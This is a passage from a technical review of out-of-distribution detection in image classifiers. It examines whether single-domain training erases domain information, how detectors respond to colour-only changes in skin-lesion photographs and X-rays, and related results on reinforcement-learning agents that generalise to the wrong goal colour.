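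Failure by one oracle does not prove that information is missing. Garrepalli also tried an oracle that had to name the known class or answer "unknown". On the CIFAR-10 network with yes-or-no outputs, it reached only 0.786, compared with 0.895 for the simpler oracle on the same activations. Someone who saw only the 0.786 result would have concluded that the representation contained little more information than the ordinary score, at 0.767, had already captured. Another oracle might do better still, so an oracle's result is not strictly an upper limit on what a better score could achieve, although Garrepalli calls it one.

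The oracle was also trained on examples from the same unknown classes as the test images, an advantage no scoring formula can match. Isolation forest and local outlier factor, two general-purpose methods that look for isolated points without examples of novelty, scored 0.593 and 0.443 on the representation from which the oracle got 0.905. Both had access to every activation, but not to information about which of the many differences between images mattered. Part of the gap between the oracle and the scoring formulas is therefore due to the formulas' lack of advance information about what the novelty will look like.

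Garrepalli infers a significant loss of information on CIFAR-100, because even the better oracle reached only 0.828 on the network that also reconstructed images. But the same kind of oracle reached only 0.857 when that network was trained on all 100 classes. The networks classified just 56% to 58% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so they may never have learned good features for these classes.

Garrepalli's experiments show that classifiers keep a lot of information that their labels don't require. But colour, lighting and background all varied during training in these datasets, so the experiments don't show what happens to an attribute that never varied.

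### A benchmark of single-domain networks

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 11 datasets that each have one visual context: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rubbish, diseased leaves, rocks and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a random third of the classes during training and repeated this with five random choices. They used the withheld classes as novel inputs from within the domain, and took novel inputs from outside it from eight other collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, three sets of everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

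They trained three kinds of network on each dataset: the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, DINOv2 (a transformer pretrained on a very broad collection of unlabelled images), and a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with supervised contrastive learning. This method pulls representations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The contrastive network has no logits, so only distance scores apply to it.

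The table shows the average FPR@95 over ten datasets. Each cell gives the figure for other domains first, then for withheld classes.

| Score | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 38.9% / 61.8% | 43.0% / 65.4% | – |
| Energy | 41.4% / 65.3% | 37.3% / 65.0% | – |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 25.8% / 64.4% | 25.4% / 61.9% | 32.9% / 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% / 59.9% | 18.5% / 62.5% | 34.7% / 62.3% |

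The averages leave out the rock photographs, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. For those photographs, the ResNet-50 did much worse on other domains, with 71.8% for the highest class probability and 44.2% for Mahalanobis distance.

With every score, other domains were easier to detect than withheld classes on average, but the pattern sometimes reverses on single datasets. For satellite images, the energy score gave 50.1% for other domains and 42.5% for withheld kinds of land use (lower means easier to detect). Yang and colleagues take such cases to confirm that domain features have collapsed. But Mahalanobis distance on the same network gave 13.7% for other domains and 51.4% for withheld classes, so the reversal depends on the score.

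For the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the figures for other domains were 53.0% with the highest class probability, 70.7% with energy, 13.2% with nearest-neighbour distance and 12.5% with Mahalanobis distance. The abstract reports 53% for handwritten digits, but the detailed results show 38.2% for digits, and 53.0% is the mean over all eight collections.

These figures are almost identical to the ones in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which suggests that the two papers share trained networks or at least test results. The two should not count as independent confirmation of each other. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also reverses the usual definition of FPR@95, and this paper may do the same. If so, the 41.0% for ReAct on chest X-rays is the share of tissue slides it flagged by mistake, not the share of X-rays it accepted.

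When DINOv2 was tested with nearest-neighbour distance, the average for other domains rose from 0.9% before training on a single domain to 25.4% afterwards. This is good evidence that single-domain training makes a change of domain harder to detect, but it doesn't show whether the domain information disappeared or only became small relative to other differences.

The contrastive networks did even worse with both distance scores, perhaps partly because their training images were randomly recoloured and randomly converted to grey. The other ResNet-50s were trained with only random crops and flips. Colour therefore varied during contrastive training but was irrelevant to the task, which may have taught these networks to ignore it. But the contrastive networks also had a different loss and no pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of recolouring.

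### How much information the errors imply

A detector's error rate sets a minimum for the information in the network. Suppose that half of the incoming images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere. Which of the two an image belongs to is then worth one bit. At the FPR@95 threshold, the detector is wrong about 5% of one half and about a share FPR of the other, so its overall error rate is

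e = (0.05 + FPR)/2.

This holds for either definition of FPR@95, since they only swap the two halves. With h for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, Fano's inequality then gives a minimum for I, the information that the representation contains about the domain:

I ≥ 1 − h((0.05 + FPR)/2).

For the highest class probability on the colon network, e is (0.05 + 0.53)/2 = 0.29 and h(e) is about 0.87, so the representation contains at least 0.13 bits. For Mahalanobis distance, e is 0.0875 and h(e) is about 0.43, so it contains at least 0.57 bits. The lower bound is 0.56 bits for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.04 bits for the energy score.

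If the four scores depend on the same representation, each number is a minimum for how much information that representation contains, so the highest one applies. The energy score gives a minimum of only 0.04 bits, but the network may have much more information than that. The table gives the minimums for four of the ResNet-50 networks.

| Training images | Energy: FPR@95 | Energy: minimum information | Mahalanobis: FPR@95 | Mahalanobis: minimum information |
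|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 70.7% | 0.04 bits | 12.5% | 0.57 bits |
| Kidney tissue | 79.2% | 0.02 bits | 3.8% | 0.74 bits |
| Satellite images | 50.1% | 0.15 bits | 13.7% | 0.55 bits |
| Food | 62.9% | 0.08 bits | 52.1% | 0.14 bits |

The kidney network is the clearest case, because its energy score is nearly useless on other domains even though the network must contain at least 74% of the information needed to recognise them. For food, neither score is strong evidence.

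Yang and colleagues use the same inequality but draw a different conclusion. They cite the 53.0% on colon tissue as a sign that networks trained on a single domain contain little information, and contrast it with 0.0% for pretrained features. The Mahalanobis result in the same table raises the minimum information from 0.13 to 0.57 bits. They concede that poor detection doesn't prove a lack of information, so the 53.0% is weak evidence of collapse.

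Fano's inequality uses only the overall error rate, so its lower bound on the representation's information about the domain is looser than it could be. The alarm is computed from the representation and can't contain more information about the domain, so the information in the alarm is also a lower bound. If an alarm based on the highest class probability accepts 95% of slides and 53% of other images, it carries 0.18 bits, compared with 0.13 from Fano's inequality. For Mahalanobis distance, the bound rises only from 0.57 to 0.58 bits.

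The figures in the table are averages over eight collections of unfamiliar images, but averaging doesn't inflate the minimums. Because the function 1 − h(e) is convex, the average of the separate minimums is at least as high as the minimum for the average error. Results vary a lot between collections. For chest X-rays, the highest class probability had an FPR@95 of 3.3%, so even the logits of the colon network contain at least 0.75 bits about whether an image is an X-ray. For textures it had 96.1%, which doesn't show that the logits contain any information about whether an image is a texture, while Mahalanobis distance had 13.2%.

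On the colon network, Mahalanobis distance, generally the best score, did worst on handwritten digits, at 27.7%. A score called NCI, which measures how well the representation aligns with the predicted class's weights and also uses the representation's length, did better, at 14.4%. So the network contained more information for detecting the digits than Mahalanobis distance captured.

### Whether the scores read the same activations

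The scores are comparable only if they come from the same network and the same layer. Yang and colleagues applied every detector to the same trained weights, the ones with the highest classification accuracy on held-out images. They do not state which layer each detector uses, but they describe the original Mahalanobis method as using intermediate features. If their version did the same, its 0.57 bits would describe an earlier layer, and some of that information might not reach the last one.

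Nearest-neighbour distance is also evidence that the information survives. *Beyond the Class Subspace* uses it as a score on the same features that feed the logits, and it implies almost as much information as Mahalanobis distance does. The layer matters more for kidney tissue, where nearest-neighbour distance had 31.6% and implies only about 0.31 bits.

The two papers also differ puzzlingly on Mahalanobis distance for the contrastive network trained on colon tissue. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports 57.1%, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports 4.1%. On withheld classes the difference is reversed, with 38.5% in the first paper and 68.9% in the second. Their results for nearest-neighbour distance almost match (21.8% and 22.0%), which suggests the networks were the same or very similar.

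A different layer, regulariser or rescaling of the features could explain this. Whatever the cause, the minimum information implied by "Mahalanobis distance" rises from 0.11 to 0.73 bits. A reader who saw only the 57.1% might have concluded that contrastive training had removed most of the domain information.

The detectors in the benchmark also had some information about the novelty, because Yang and colleagues chose their settings using validation images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the eight unfamiliar collections. This probably makes the error rates lower than they would be for a user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. It doesn't weaken the information argument, because an oracle may use such examples too.

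### An unfamiliar domain changes more than domain features

The minimums show that a network can distinguish its own domain from others, but not which image properties it uses to do so. The collapse theorem concerns domain features that are independent of the class features, and a photograph of a street differs from a slide of colon tissue in both. The photograph has no glands or cell nuclei, so the features that normally identify a tissue type may respond weakly or in combinations that no slide produces. A detector could therefore flag the photograph even if the network had retained no information about staining or microscopes.

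Suppose a network trained on grey shapes records corners and sides perfectly but doesn't record colour at all. It could still flag colour photographs of dogs very well, because dogs have no neat corners. The information bound might give 0.9 bits, none of it about colour. But the network would completely fail to flag a grey triangle that someone had recoloured.

Good detection therefore refutes the claim that domains are indistinguishable in the representation, but not the theorem's narrower claim about independent domain features. Results for withheld classes are only weak evidence on the narrower claim. Withheld tissue types differ from familiar ones in class features but share their domain. Mahalanobis distance scored 40.8% on them and 12.5% on other domains, where lower is better. The better result on other domains could come from domain features, or from class features that are even less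 like those of the familiar slides.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about colour because it changes so much at once. Replacing a slide with a street scene alters texture, sharpness, outlines and the arrangement of objects, as well as the range of colours. Any of these changes could trigger the detector. A network that detects most such replacements might still miss a slide with an unusual stain.

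### How many directions the representation uses

*Beyond the Class Subspace* looks at the representations themselves. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the training images, which is roughly the number of directions over which their variation spreads. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along independent directions, it is

r = exp(−p₁·ln p₁ − p₂·ln p₂ − …).

The effective rank is 5 when variation is spread equally over five directions. It is about 1.4 when two directions have shares of 90% and 10%, because the smaller one contributes little. With k classes, the class centres span at most k − 1 directions, so an effective rank close to k suggests that little other variation remains.

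The table shows this for the eight ResNet-50 networks, along with the share of variance within classes and the FPR@95 for other domains.

| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 53.0% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
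| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 76.7% | 3.7% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 49.8% | 13.7% |
| Rubbish | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 71.3% | 46.5% |

The representation has 2,048 possible directions, but in six of the eight networks its effective rank is between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. Yang and colleagues call these severe cases. The rubbish and rock networks, whose effective ranks are 13 and 62 times the number of classes, serve as controls. According to Yang and colleagues, images within one class of rubbish or rock look so different from each other that training can't remove the variation without losing necessary information.

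The yoga-pose network fits the pattern less well than its effective rank suggests. Nearly two thirds of its variance lies within classes, so the representation has not shrunk to four points. It varies in few directions, but much of that variation is unrelated to the pose.

The measurements are strong evidence that training on a single domain often compresses the representations of familiar images, but much weaker evidence that this compression causes missed detections. If it did, the rock and rubbish networks, whose representations are less compressed, should detect other domains more easily than the other networks do. Instead, their mean FPR@95 is higher (worse) than that of the six severe cases, at 30.5% against 19.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 53.0% against 49.6% with the highest class probability. Colon tissue has the most compressed representation by either measure and one of the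 best Mahalanobis results, while rocks have the least compressed and one of the worst.

Two controls are too few to settle the question, and the rock dataset is a difficult control. Its network had only about 1,250 training images and classified 67% of test images correctly. The dataset also mixes close-ups with whole rock formations and includes what looks like a marble countertop. A detector that has to accept all of these will accept many other images too. The comparison still shows that a high effective rank is not enough for good detection.

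Compression can even make detection easier. In the colon network, the variance within classes is 0.0067 out of a total of 0.7765. A typical slide therefore lies about 0.08 from its class centre, while the class centres lie about 0.88 from the overall centre. An unfamiliar image that landed 0.3 from every class centre would be nearly four times as far out as a typical slide. This tight clustering may be why distance scores do so well on that network.

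How well they do depends on where the network represents unfamiliar images, so the most useful measurement is how much of an image's representation lies outside the class subspace. Yang and colleagues compared the average size of this part for familiar and unfamiliar images. It was larger for unfamiliar images in 28 of 30 training runs for the six severe cases, and in all ten runs for rocks and rubbish.

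The direction of the effect is fairly clear, although the runs are not independent, because each dataset supplied five runs with overlapping images. If they were independent coin tosses, a result as lopsided as 28 out of 30 would occur about four times in ten million. The counts don't measure the size of the effect. A few extreme images can also raise an average, and a detector would then still classify most unfamiliar images as normal.

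This result is more consistent with information surviving in the representation than with it being absent. The paper's theorem about nearest-neighbour distance requires unfamiliar images to have little activity outside the class subspace, but in the measurements they usually have more there than familiar images do. The cause of that activity is unclear, since an odd texture or outline might produce it as easily as a new colour.

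Yang and colleagues also report that the effective rank of DINOv2 falls during training on a single domain, while its FPR@95 tends to rise. These findings and the increase from 0.9% to 25.4% for nearest-neighbour distance together support a weaker form of the missing-feature view, in which training gradually shrinks differences between domains instead of erasing them.

### How far the two explanations survive

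The colon, kidney and satellite networks, each trained on one domain, retain some information that distinguishes other domains. The energy score and the highest class probability do poorly on these networks mainly because they fail to use that information. On food and rocks, every score that used the network's own features did badly, so a loss of information could still explain much of the failure. Nobody appears to have run an oracle on those two networks in this benchmark, although that would be the obvious next step.

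The same five researchers wrote both papers on collapse, and the papers seem to share many of their results. An independent group would need to repeat the measurements, preferably stating the regulariser and layer for each score.

The question remains open for inputs that differ only in colour. The algebra for grey images suggests that a short training run leaves much of a pretrained network's response to colour intact in the first layer, but none of these experiments shows whether that response reaches the last layer. An oracle could test this with matched red and grey shapes at each layer, before and after training. If it succeeded everywhere except in the last layer, both explanations would be partly right, because the network would still respond to colour but a detector using the last layer, as is usual, could not use that response.

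## What detectors do when only the colour changes

Tests that replace a tissue slide with a street scene cannot show whether a detector would flag a red triangle, because they change much more than colour. The most direct evidence comes from Anthony and colleagues, who compared how well detectors flag the same kind of object in different colours. Most detectors found an object harder to detect when its colour was less like anything the network had learned to classify, although one might expect the reverse.

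This was named the Invisible Gorilla Effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

### Ink marks on photographs of skin

The main experiments use ISIC, a public collection of photographs of skin lesions. Some contain artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis, such as a doctor's ink marks or a colour chart beside the lesion. Anthony and colleagues selected 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or charts, and trained networks on them to classify lesions as malignant or benign. They started from random weights, did not recolour the training images, and repeated the training 25 times with different random seeds. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs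 with ink or a chart.

The full study also includes chest X-rays and manufactured items. It covers 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, three network designs and seven benchmarks. The researchers labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact.

The average lesion is reddish brown, with red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77 out of 255. An artefact counted as similar if its average colour was close enough to this colour. For charts the limit was a distance of 90, so red, orange and yellow (43 to 86) counted as similar, and green, blue, black and grey (100 to 130) as dissimilar. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

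The paper's headline result is that Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The AUROC was 0.770 for red ink and 0.636 for the three dissimilar inks together. Nearest-neighbour distance had a similar gap. At the threshold that accepts 80% of clean photographs, it accepted 24% of photographs with red ink and 57% of photographs with the other inks.

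The marks also affected the diagnosis. In Anthony and colleagues' conference slides, a ResNet-18 classified 90.8% of clean photographs correctly, but 74.3% of out-of-distribution ones. Black ink reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points, less than half the loss from purple ink. Accuracy and detection were only weakly correlated across the ink colours (r = 0.39), but four colours are too few to conclude much from this.

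The evidence on red ink is limited. Anthony and colleagues count 1,481 test photographs with only purple ink and 839 with only black, but just 22 with only red and 22 with only green. The difference between red and green is highly significant across the 25 training runs (p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶), but every run used the same few photographs. The p-value is therefore evidence that the result holds when the network is retrained, but not that it would hold for other photographs. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.77 measured on 22 images has a standard error of about 0.06. The gap between red and green is 0.134, a little over twice that.

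They also chose the best configuration separately for each kind of artefact, including which of 66 layers to use for Mahalanobis distance. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black in most layers, but not in all. An engineer has to choose one layer in advance, without knowing what colour the next mark will be.

### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Photographs with red ink might differ from the rest in other ways, such as coming from a different clinic. To rule this out for the charts, Anthony and colleagues outlined each chart and shifted its average colour without changing its texture or the rest of the photograph. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion.

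The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on the ResNet-18 networks. Residual measures the part of a representation that lies outside the main directions of variation.

| Detector | Red ink | Other inks | Similar charts | Other charts | Recoloured to match lesions | Recoloured black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.938 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.859 |
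| Residual | 0.660 | 0.583 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| Highest class probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.617 | 0.553 |

When the red, orange and yellow charts were turned black, their detection advantage moved with the colour for all 30 methods that work on an already trained classifier, though for Mahalanobis distance the difference was only 0.023. If the clinic, the camera or the size of the chart had caused the advantage, the same charts should have stayed easier to detect after the change.

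Residual's AUROC fell from about 0.93 to about 0.68 whichever colour the charts received, so the recolouring must have altered something besides colour that this detector relies on. Comparing the two recoloured groups with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the originals. The largest differences come from ink, which had no such control.

The X-ray experiment is evidence against another possibility, that certain colours or brightnesses are easier to detect whatever the network has learned. Anthony and colleagues trained networks on 5,213 chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. They then added a small square, covering 1% of the image, at a random position in each test X-ray and varied its brightness. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest squares to the darkest. When they scaled the brightness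 of the heart by one third in every image and trained new networks, the dark squares became easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest.

The reversal shows that bright squares are not inherently easier to detect. It is also evidence against the idea that the rarest brightness is the easiest to detect, because darkening the hearts added dark pixels to the training images yet made dark squares easier to detect.

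This experiment does not establish that the heart matters because of its role in the diagnosis. Darkening the hearts changed both the training images and the part of the image that the network has to examine. A useful control would be to darken a region of the same size that has no bearing on the diagnosis. If dark squares became easier to detect then too, relevance to the task would not be the explanation.

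There is already some reason to doubt that the lower AUROC for dissimilar colours comes from what the classifier learned to attend to. Deep SVDD also had a lower AUROC for these colours, and it does not use the classifier. It trains a separate network to place all clean images close to one point, and never uses the diagnosis, so what the classifier learned cannot explain its result.

### Detectors based on features and on confidence

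Anthony and colleagues divide the 30 methods for trained classifiers into two families. The 17 feature-based methods, such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, score the activations of a hidden layer. The 13 confidence-based methods use the output or the last layer before it. Averaged over ink and charts, AUROC was 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours with the feature-based methods and 1.5 points lower with the confidence-based ones. It was 6.5 points lower with the five methods that change how the classifier is built or trained and 6.8 points lower with the five that use a separate model, but results varied widely within both groups.

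They conclude that feature-based detectors are affected more. This is less convincing when the published results are split by benchmark. The table shows how much higher AUROC is, on average, for lesion-like colours, in percentage points.

| Family | Ink | Charts | Recoloured charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 12.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Confidence-based | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The two families perform almost equally on the original charts, and the confidence-based methods' performance drops slightly more on the recoloured ones. The whole difference between the families comes from the ink benchmark, which has 22 red images. Part of the reason may be that some feature-based methods detect charts so well in any colour that recolouring barely lowers their performance. The researchers left out charts that cover more than 10% of the photograph, because detectors catch almost all of those. But the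 claim about families still rests on a small set of photographs.

The other two network designs gave similar results. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC in a transformer was 0.795 for red ink and 0.694 for other inks. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, it was 0.800 for red ink and 0.524 for other inks. For charts, the difference was only 0.003 in both networks.

A detector can have a small colour gap and still be poor. The highest class probability loses only 0.021 on dissimilar charts, but it barely detects charts of any colour. Mahalanobis distance loses 0.013 and still reaches 0.954. For dissimilar ink, the highest class probability does better, at 0.687 compared with 0.636 for Mahalanobis distance.

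Only one method had no consistent drop on the three skin benchmarks. It reconstructs each photograph with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and measures the error pixel by pixel. This takes about 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance.

### Removing the directions that respond to colour

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to variance. They took the activations of an early layer of ResNet-18 and found the independent directions in which these activations vary across clean photographs. For each direction, they measured how well position along it separates artefacts in lesion-like colours from those in other colours, on a scale from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47). The researchers suggest this is why Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the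 variance, does worse on dissimilar colours.

To remedy this, they used the chart photographs to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions, removed those directions from the activations and tested detection on the ink photographs. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for dissimilar ink but barely changed for red ink (0.770 to 0.775). The AUROC of a score based on the length of the activation vector rose from 0.529 to 0.745 for dissimilar ink.

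Detection depends a lot on how many directions are removed. Detection of dissimilar ink reached 0.670 with two directions removed but fell to 0.594 with ten, and detection of red ink fell to 0.537. For one method, XOOD-M, removing five made detection worse for every colour. The remedy also requires examples of artefacts in several colours, which an engineer does not have for a change nobody anticipated.

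The improvement is odd if the only problem is that Mahalanobis distance gives these directions too little weight. Every direction adds something to the squared distance, or at worst nothing, so removing five directions can only lower an image's score. Detection can improve only if clean photographs lose more than inked ones. Suppose a direction has a variance of 100. A clean photograph typically lies about 10 from the centre and adds 1 to its score. If an inked photograph lies only 5 from the centre, it adds 0.25, and removing the direction costs the clean photograph 0.75 more. In the colour-sensitive directions, then, many photographs with dissimilar ink must have looked more ordinary than clean ones. (This assumes the same layer before and after, which the paper does not make clear.)

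Division by the variance also cannot explain the results for nearest-neighbour distance, which does not divide by it. Its gap between red and other inks was 0.156, larger than the 0.134 for Mahalanobis distance. A simpler explanation could account for both results: clean photographs spread out widely along these directions, so a mark that moves the representation along them may still leave it among familiar images. For instance, photographs of skin contain dark hairs and moles, and black ink may produce similar activations.

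### Colour jitter during training

The other remedy they tried was colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of each training image. They used a light version (strength 0.2) and a heavy one (0.8), and trained ten ResNet-18 networks with each. Neither version changed the hue, so jitter could make a red lesion paler or darker, but not green.

The table gives AUROC for red ink first, then for the other inks.

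| Change | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 / 0.636 | 0.857 / 0.701 | 0.698 / 0.687 |
| Light jitter | 0.856 / 0.709 | 0.901 / 0.773 | 0.635 / 0.718 |
| Heavy jitter | 0.873 / 0.752 | 0.879 / 0.792 | 0.584 / 0.717 |

With Mahalanobis distance, jitter improved detection of every ink but left the gap about as wide. With nearest-neighbour distance, heavy jitter narrowed the gap from 0.156 to 0.087. With the highest class probability, jitter made red ink harder to detect and other inks slightly easier, which reversed the effect. In the transformer, light jitter lowered this score's AUROC for red ink from 0.692 to 0.488, slightly below chance.

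Light jitter lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.1 percentage points, but heavy jitter lowered it by 5.5. Anthony and colleagues fairly conclude that jitter is not a reliable remedy for the gap. Still, light jitter seems worth the small loss of accuracy for someone who uses a distance score and wants to miss fewer marks of any colour.

### High variance or low variance

These results seem to conflict with the theory of collapse. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues argue that the signal of a new domain lies in low-variance directions, which detectors neglect. Anthony and colleagues, however, find that the signal of a new colour lies in high-variance directions, and argue that detectors fail because they neglect those.

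The two results may differ because colour varied a lot in the skin photographs. Patients have different skin tones, lesions range from pink to nearly black, and lighting changes from clinic to clinic, so a network trained on these photographs will probably have directions along which colour varies widely. After training on grey images, such a direction would have no variance. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper makes the comparison.

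That idea gets some support from Yang and colleagues, who explain their rock and rubbish networks by saying that varied images limit compression. Skin lesions probably also vary a lot within a class, although nobody seems to have published the effective rank of these skin classifiers.

The jitter experiment is a rough test of whether variation in training makes a change of colour harder to detect with Mahalanobis distance. If it does, adding jitter should lower AUROC. But AUROC for dissimilar ink rose with jitter, from 0.636 to 0.709 and then 0.752. This counts against the simple version of the inference and is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' view that colour jitter contributes to collapse by suppressing variation in style. The test is not decisive, because jitter did not change the hue and may also have led the networks to learn different features.

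The two papers also measured different layers, which may matter more than the difference between attributes. Yang and colleagues found collapse in the last layer before the class scores, where compression helps classification most. Anthony and colleagues found the colour directions in one of the first layers of ResNet-18, where activations still follow the brightness and colour of small patches. A change of colour could lie along high-variance directions early in a network and low-variance ones at the end. Measuring the variance of the colour directions at every layer of one network would test this.

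If the inference is right, the skin results do not apply to the grey triangles, where Mahalanobis distance with a small regulariser should detect any response to colour that the layer still has.

### Agents trained to reach a yellow line

An older experiment suggests how unpredictable that response could be, although it tested agents that learn by trial and error, not image classifiers. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent usually went to the gem, as if it had learned to look for yellow things and not for lines. The goal's colour and shape were both constant during training, so the agent had no reason in training to prefer either.

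Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a smaller maze that took 40 minutes to train on instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most went to the yellow gem instead of the red line. But when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, many went to the line and others to the gem.

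This happens because images store colour as separate red, green and blue values. Pure yellow has full red and green values and no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both. Suppose one unit has weights of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green, and another has 0.1 and 0.9. Both give 1 for yellow, but for pure red the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. An agent that relies on the second unit would barely detect a red line, but would respond to a green line almost as strongly as to the yellow one from training. As with the grey triangles, the training images do little to determine the difference between a unit's two weights, so it depends largely on their starting values.

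To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and offered a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. How often an agent chose green over red also predicted how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The rest of the variation is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, and a choice of channel alone cannot produce that pattern.

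Another 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one was fully competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Its training procedure differed from the others' only in the random seed.

These agents had no OOD detector, and they saw other colours in the walls and, in the first experiments, the backgrounds. The results still show that a network's response to an untrained colour can be strong after one training run and weak after another, even if both networks solve the training task equally well. A detector that uses such a network's activations might therefore catch a new colour in some runs and miss it in others.

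### Experiments that come close

The ideal experiment would train a classifier on objects of one colour, change only the colour at test, and report how often the classifier labels the images correctly and how often a detector flags them. A brief search found no study that does all of this, though one may well exist. The skin photographs don't meet this standard because colour varied in training and the ink or chart is a new object as well as a new colour.

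The nearest design is in *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024). It trains networks on black-and-white images of handwritten digits from MNIST, stored with three colour channels, and tests them on the same kind of digits in random colours. This is almost exactly the example of the grey classifier and the red triangle. However, the paper examines whether the learned representations remain useful for coloured digits, which is closer to measuring accuracy than to testing whether a detector would flag them.

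Most other work with coloured digits makes colour predict the label. In the standard version, which *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and in some training sets colour predicts the label better than shape does. A network that relies on colour fails when the relation reverses. Both colours are familiar from training, so this tests only whether a network learned the wrong cue.

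*Deephys* (2023) comes closer to measuring novelty. It gave each digit class its own colour in training and then examined how single units responded to other colours. For a unit that responded to dark yellow, the paper's ratio of maximum activations was 83.6% when dark yellow appeared on a different digit, which counts as low novelty, and 23.4% when the colours were entirely new. Shifting all the colours by a small constant amount produced very little novelty. The unit thus registered a new colour mainly by failing to respond, much as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. But the unit developed because dark yellow helped to identify a digit, and nothing in a grey training set would favour such a unit.

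*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tests the reverse case, where the colour is familiar and the class is new. It trained networks on the digits 0 and 1 against red, purple, green and pink backgrounds. The difficult test images show other digits on the same backgrounds.

The metal nuts in Anthony and colleagues' study may be the closest case with real photographs and a detector. The nuts are nearly grey, and their colour presumably varies little between photographs. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.710 for nuts with black ink and 0.369 for those with blue ink, so blue-inked nuts tended to score as more familiar than clean ones. But there were only eight photographs of each ink colour. The average colours of the two inks were almost equally far from that of the nuts, at 41 and 45 on a scale that goes up to 442, so similarity of colour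 is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The missing experiment needs only a small network, black-and-white training digits, and coloured test digits that match the originals in average brightness. Accuracy and AUROC should be reported separately, because a network that ignores colour would label every coloured digit correctly and flag none of them. Each training run should also be reported separately. If half the networks reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the other half 0.45, the average would be 0.70, even though no network scored near that.

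## Does wider training data make the network flag the change or ignore it?

Adding coloured shapes is an obvious remedy for a network trained only on grey ones, but the effect depends on how they are labelled. Labelling red triangles "triangle" encourages the network to ignore colour, whereas labelling them "unfamiliar" encourages it to respond to colour. Engineers therefore have to decide which behaviour they want before they widen the training data, and researchers disagree about which is better.

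### Whether a harmless change needs an alarm

Li and colleagues argue against flagging such changes. Many users would rather have the right label than a warning when an image is noisy, comes from another hospital or shows typed characters instead of handwritten ones. Engineers also design networks to give the same answer under such changes. A convolutional network, for example, responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, and training on randomly altered images extends this to other changes. An alarm based on such a network's class probabilities works against that design.

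False alarms also discard correct answers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors at thresholds that reject 75% of images from new classes. Those thresholds also rejected many corrupted or restyled images of familiar classes that the classifier had labelled correctly.

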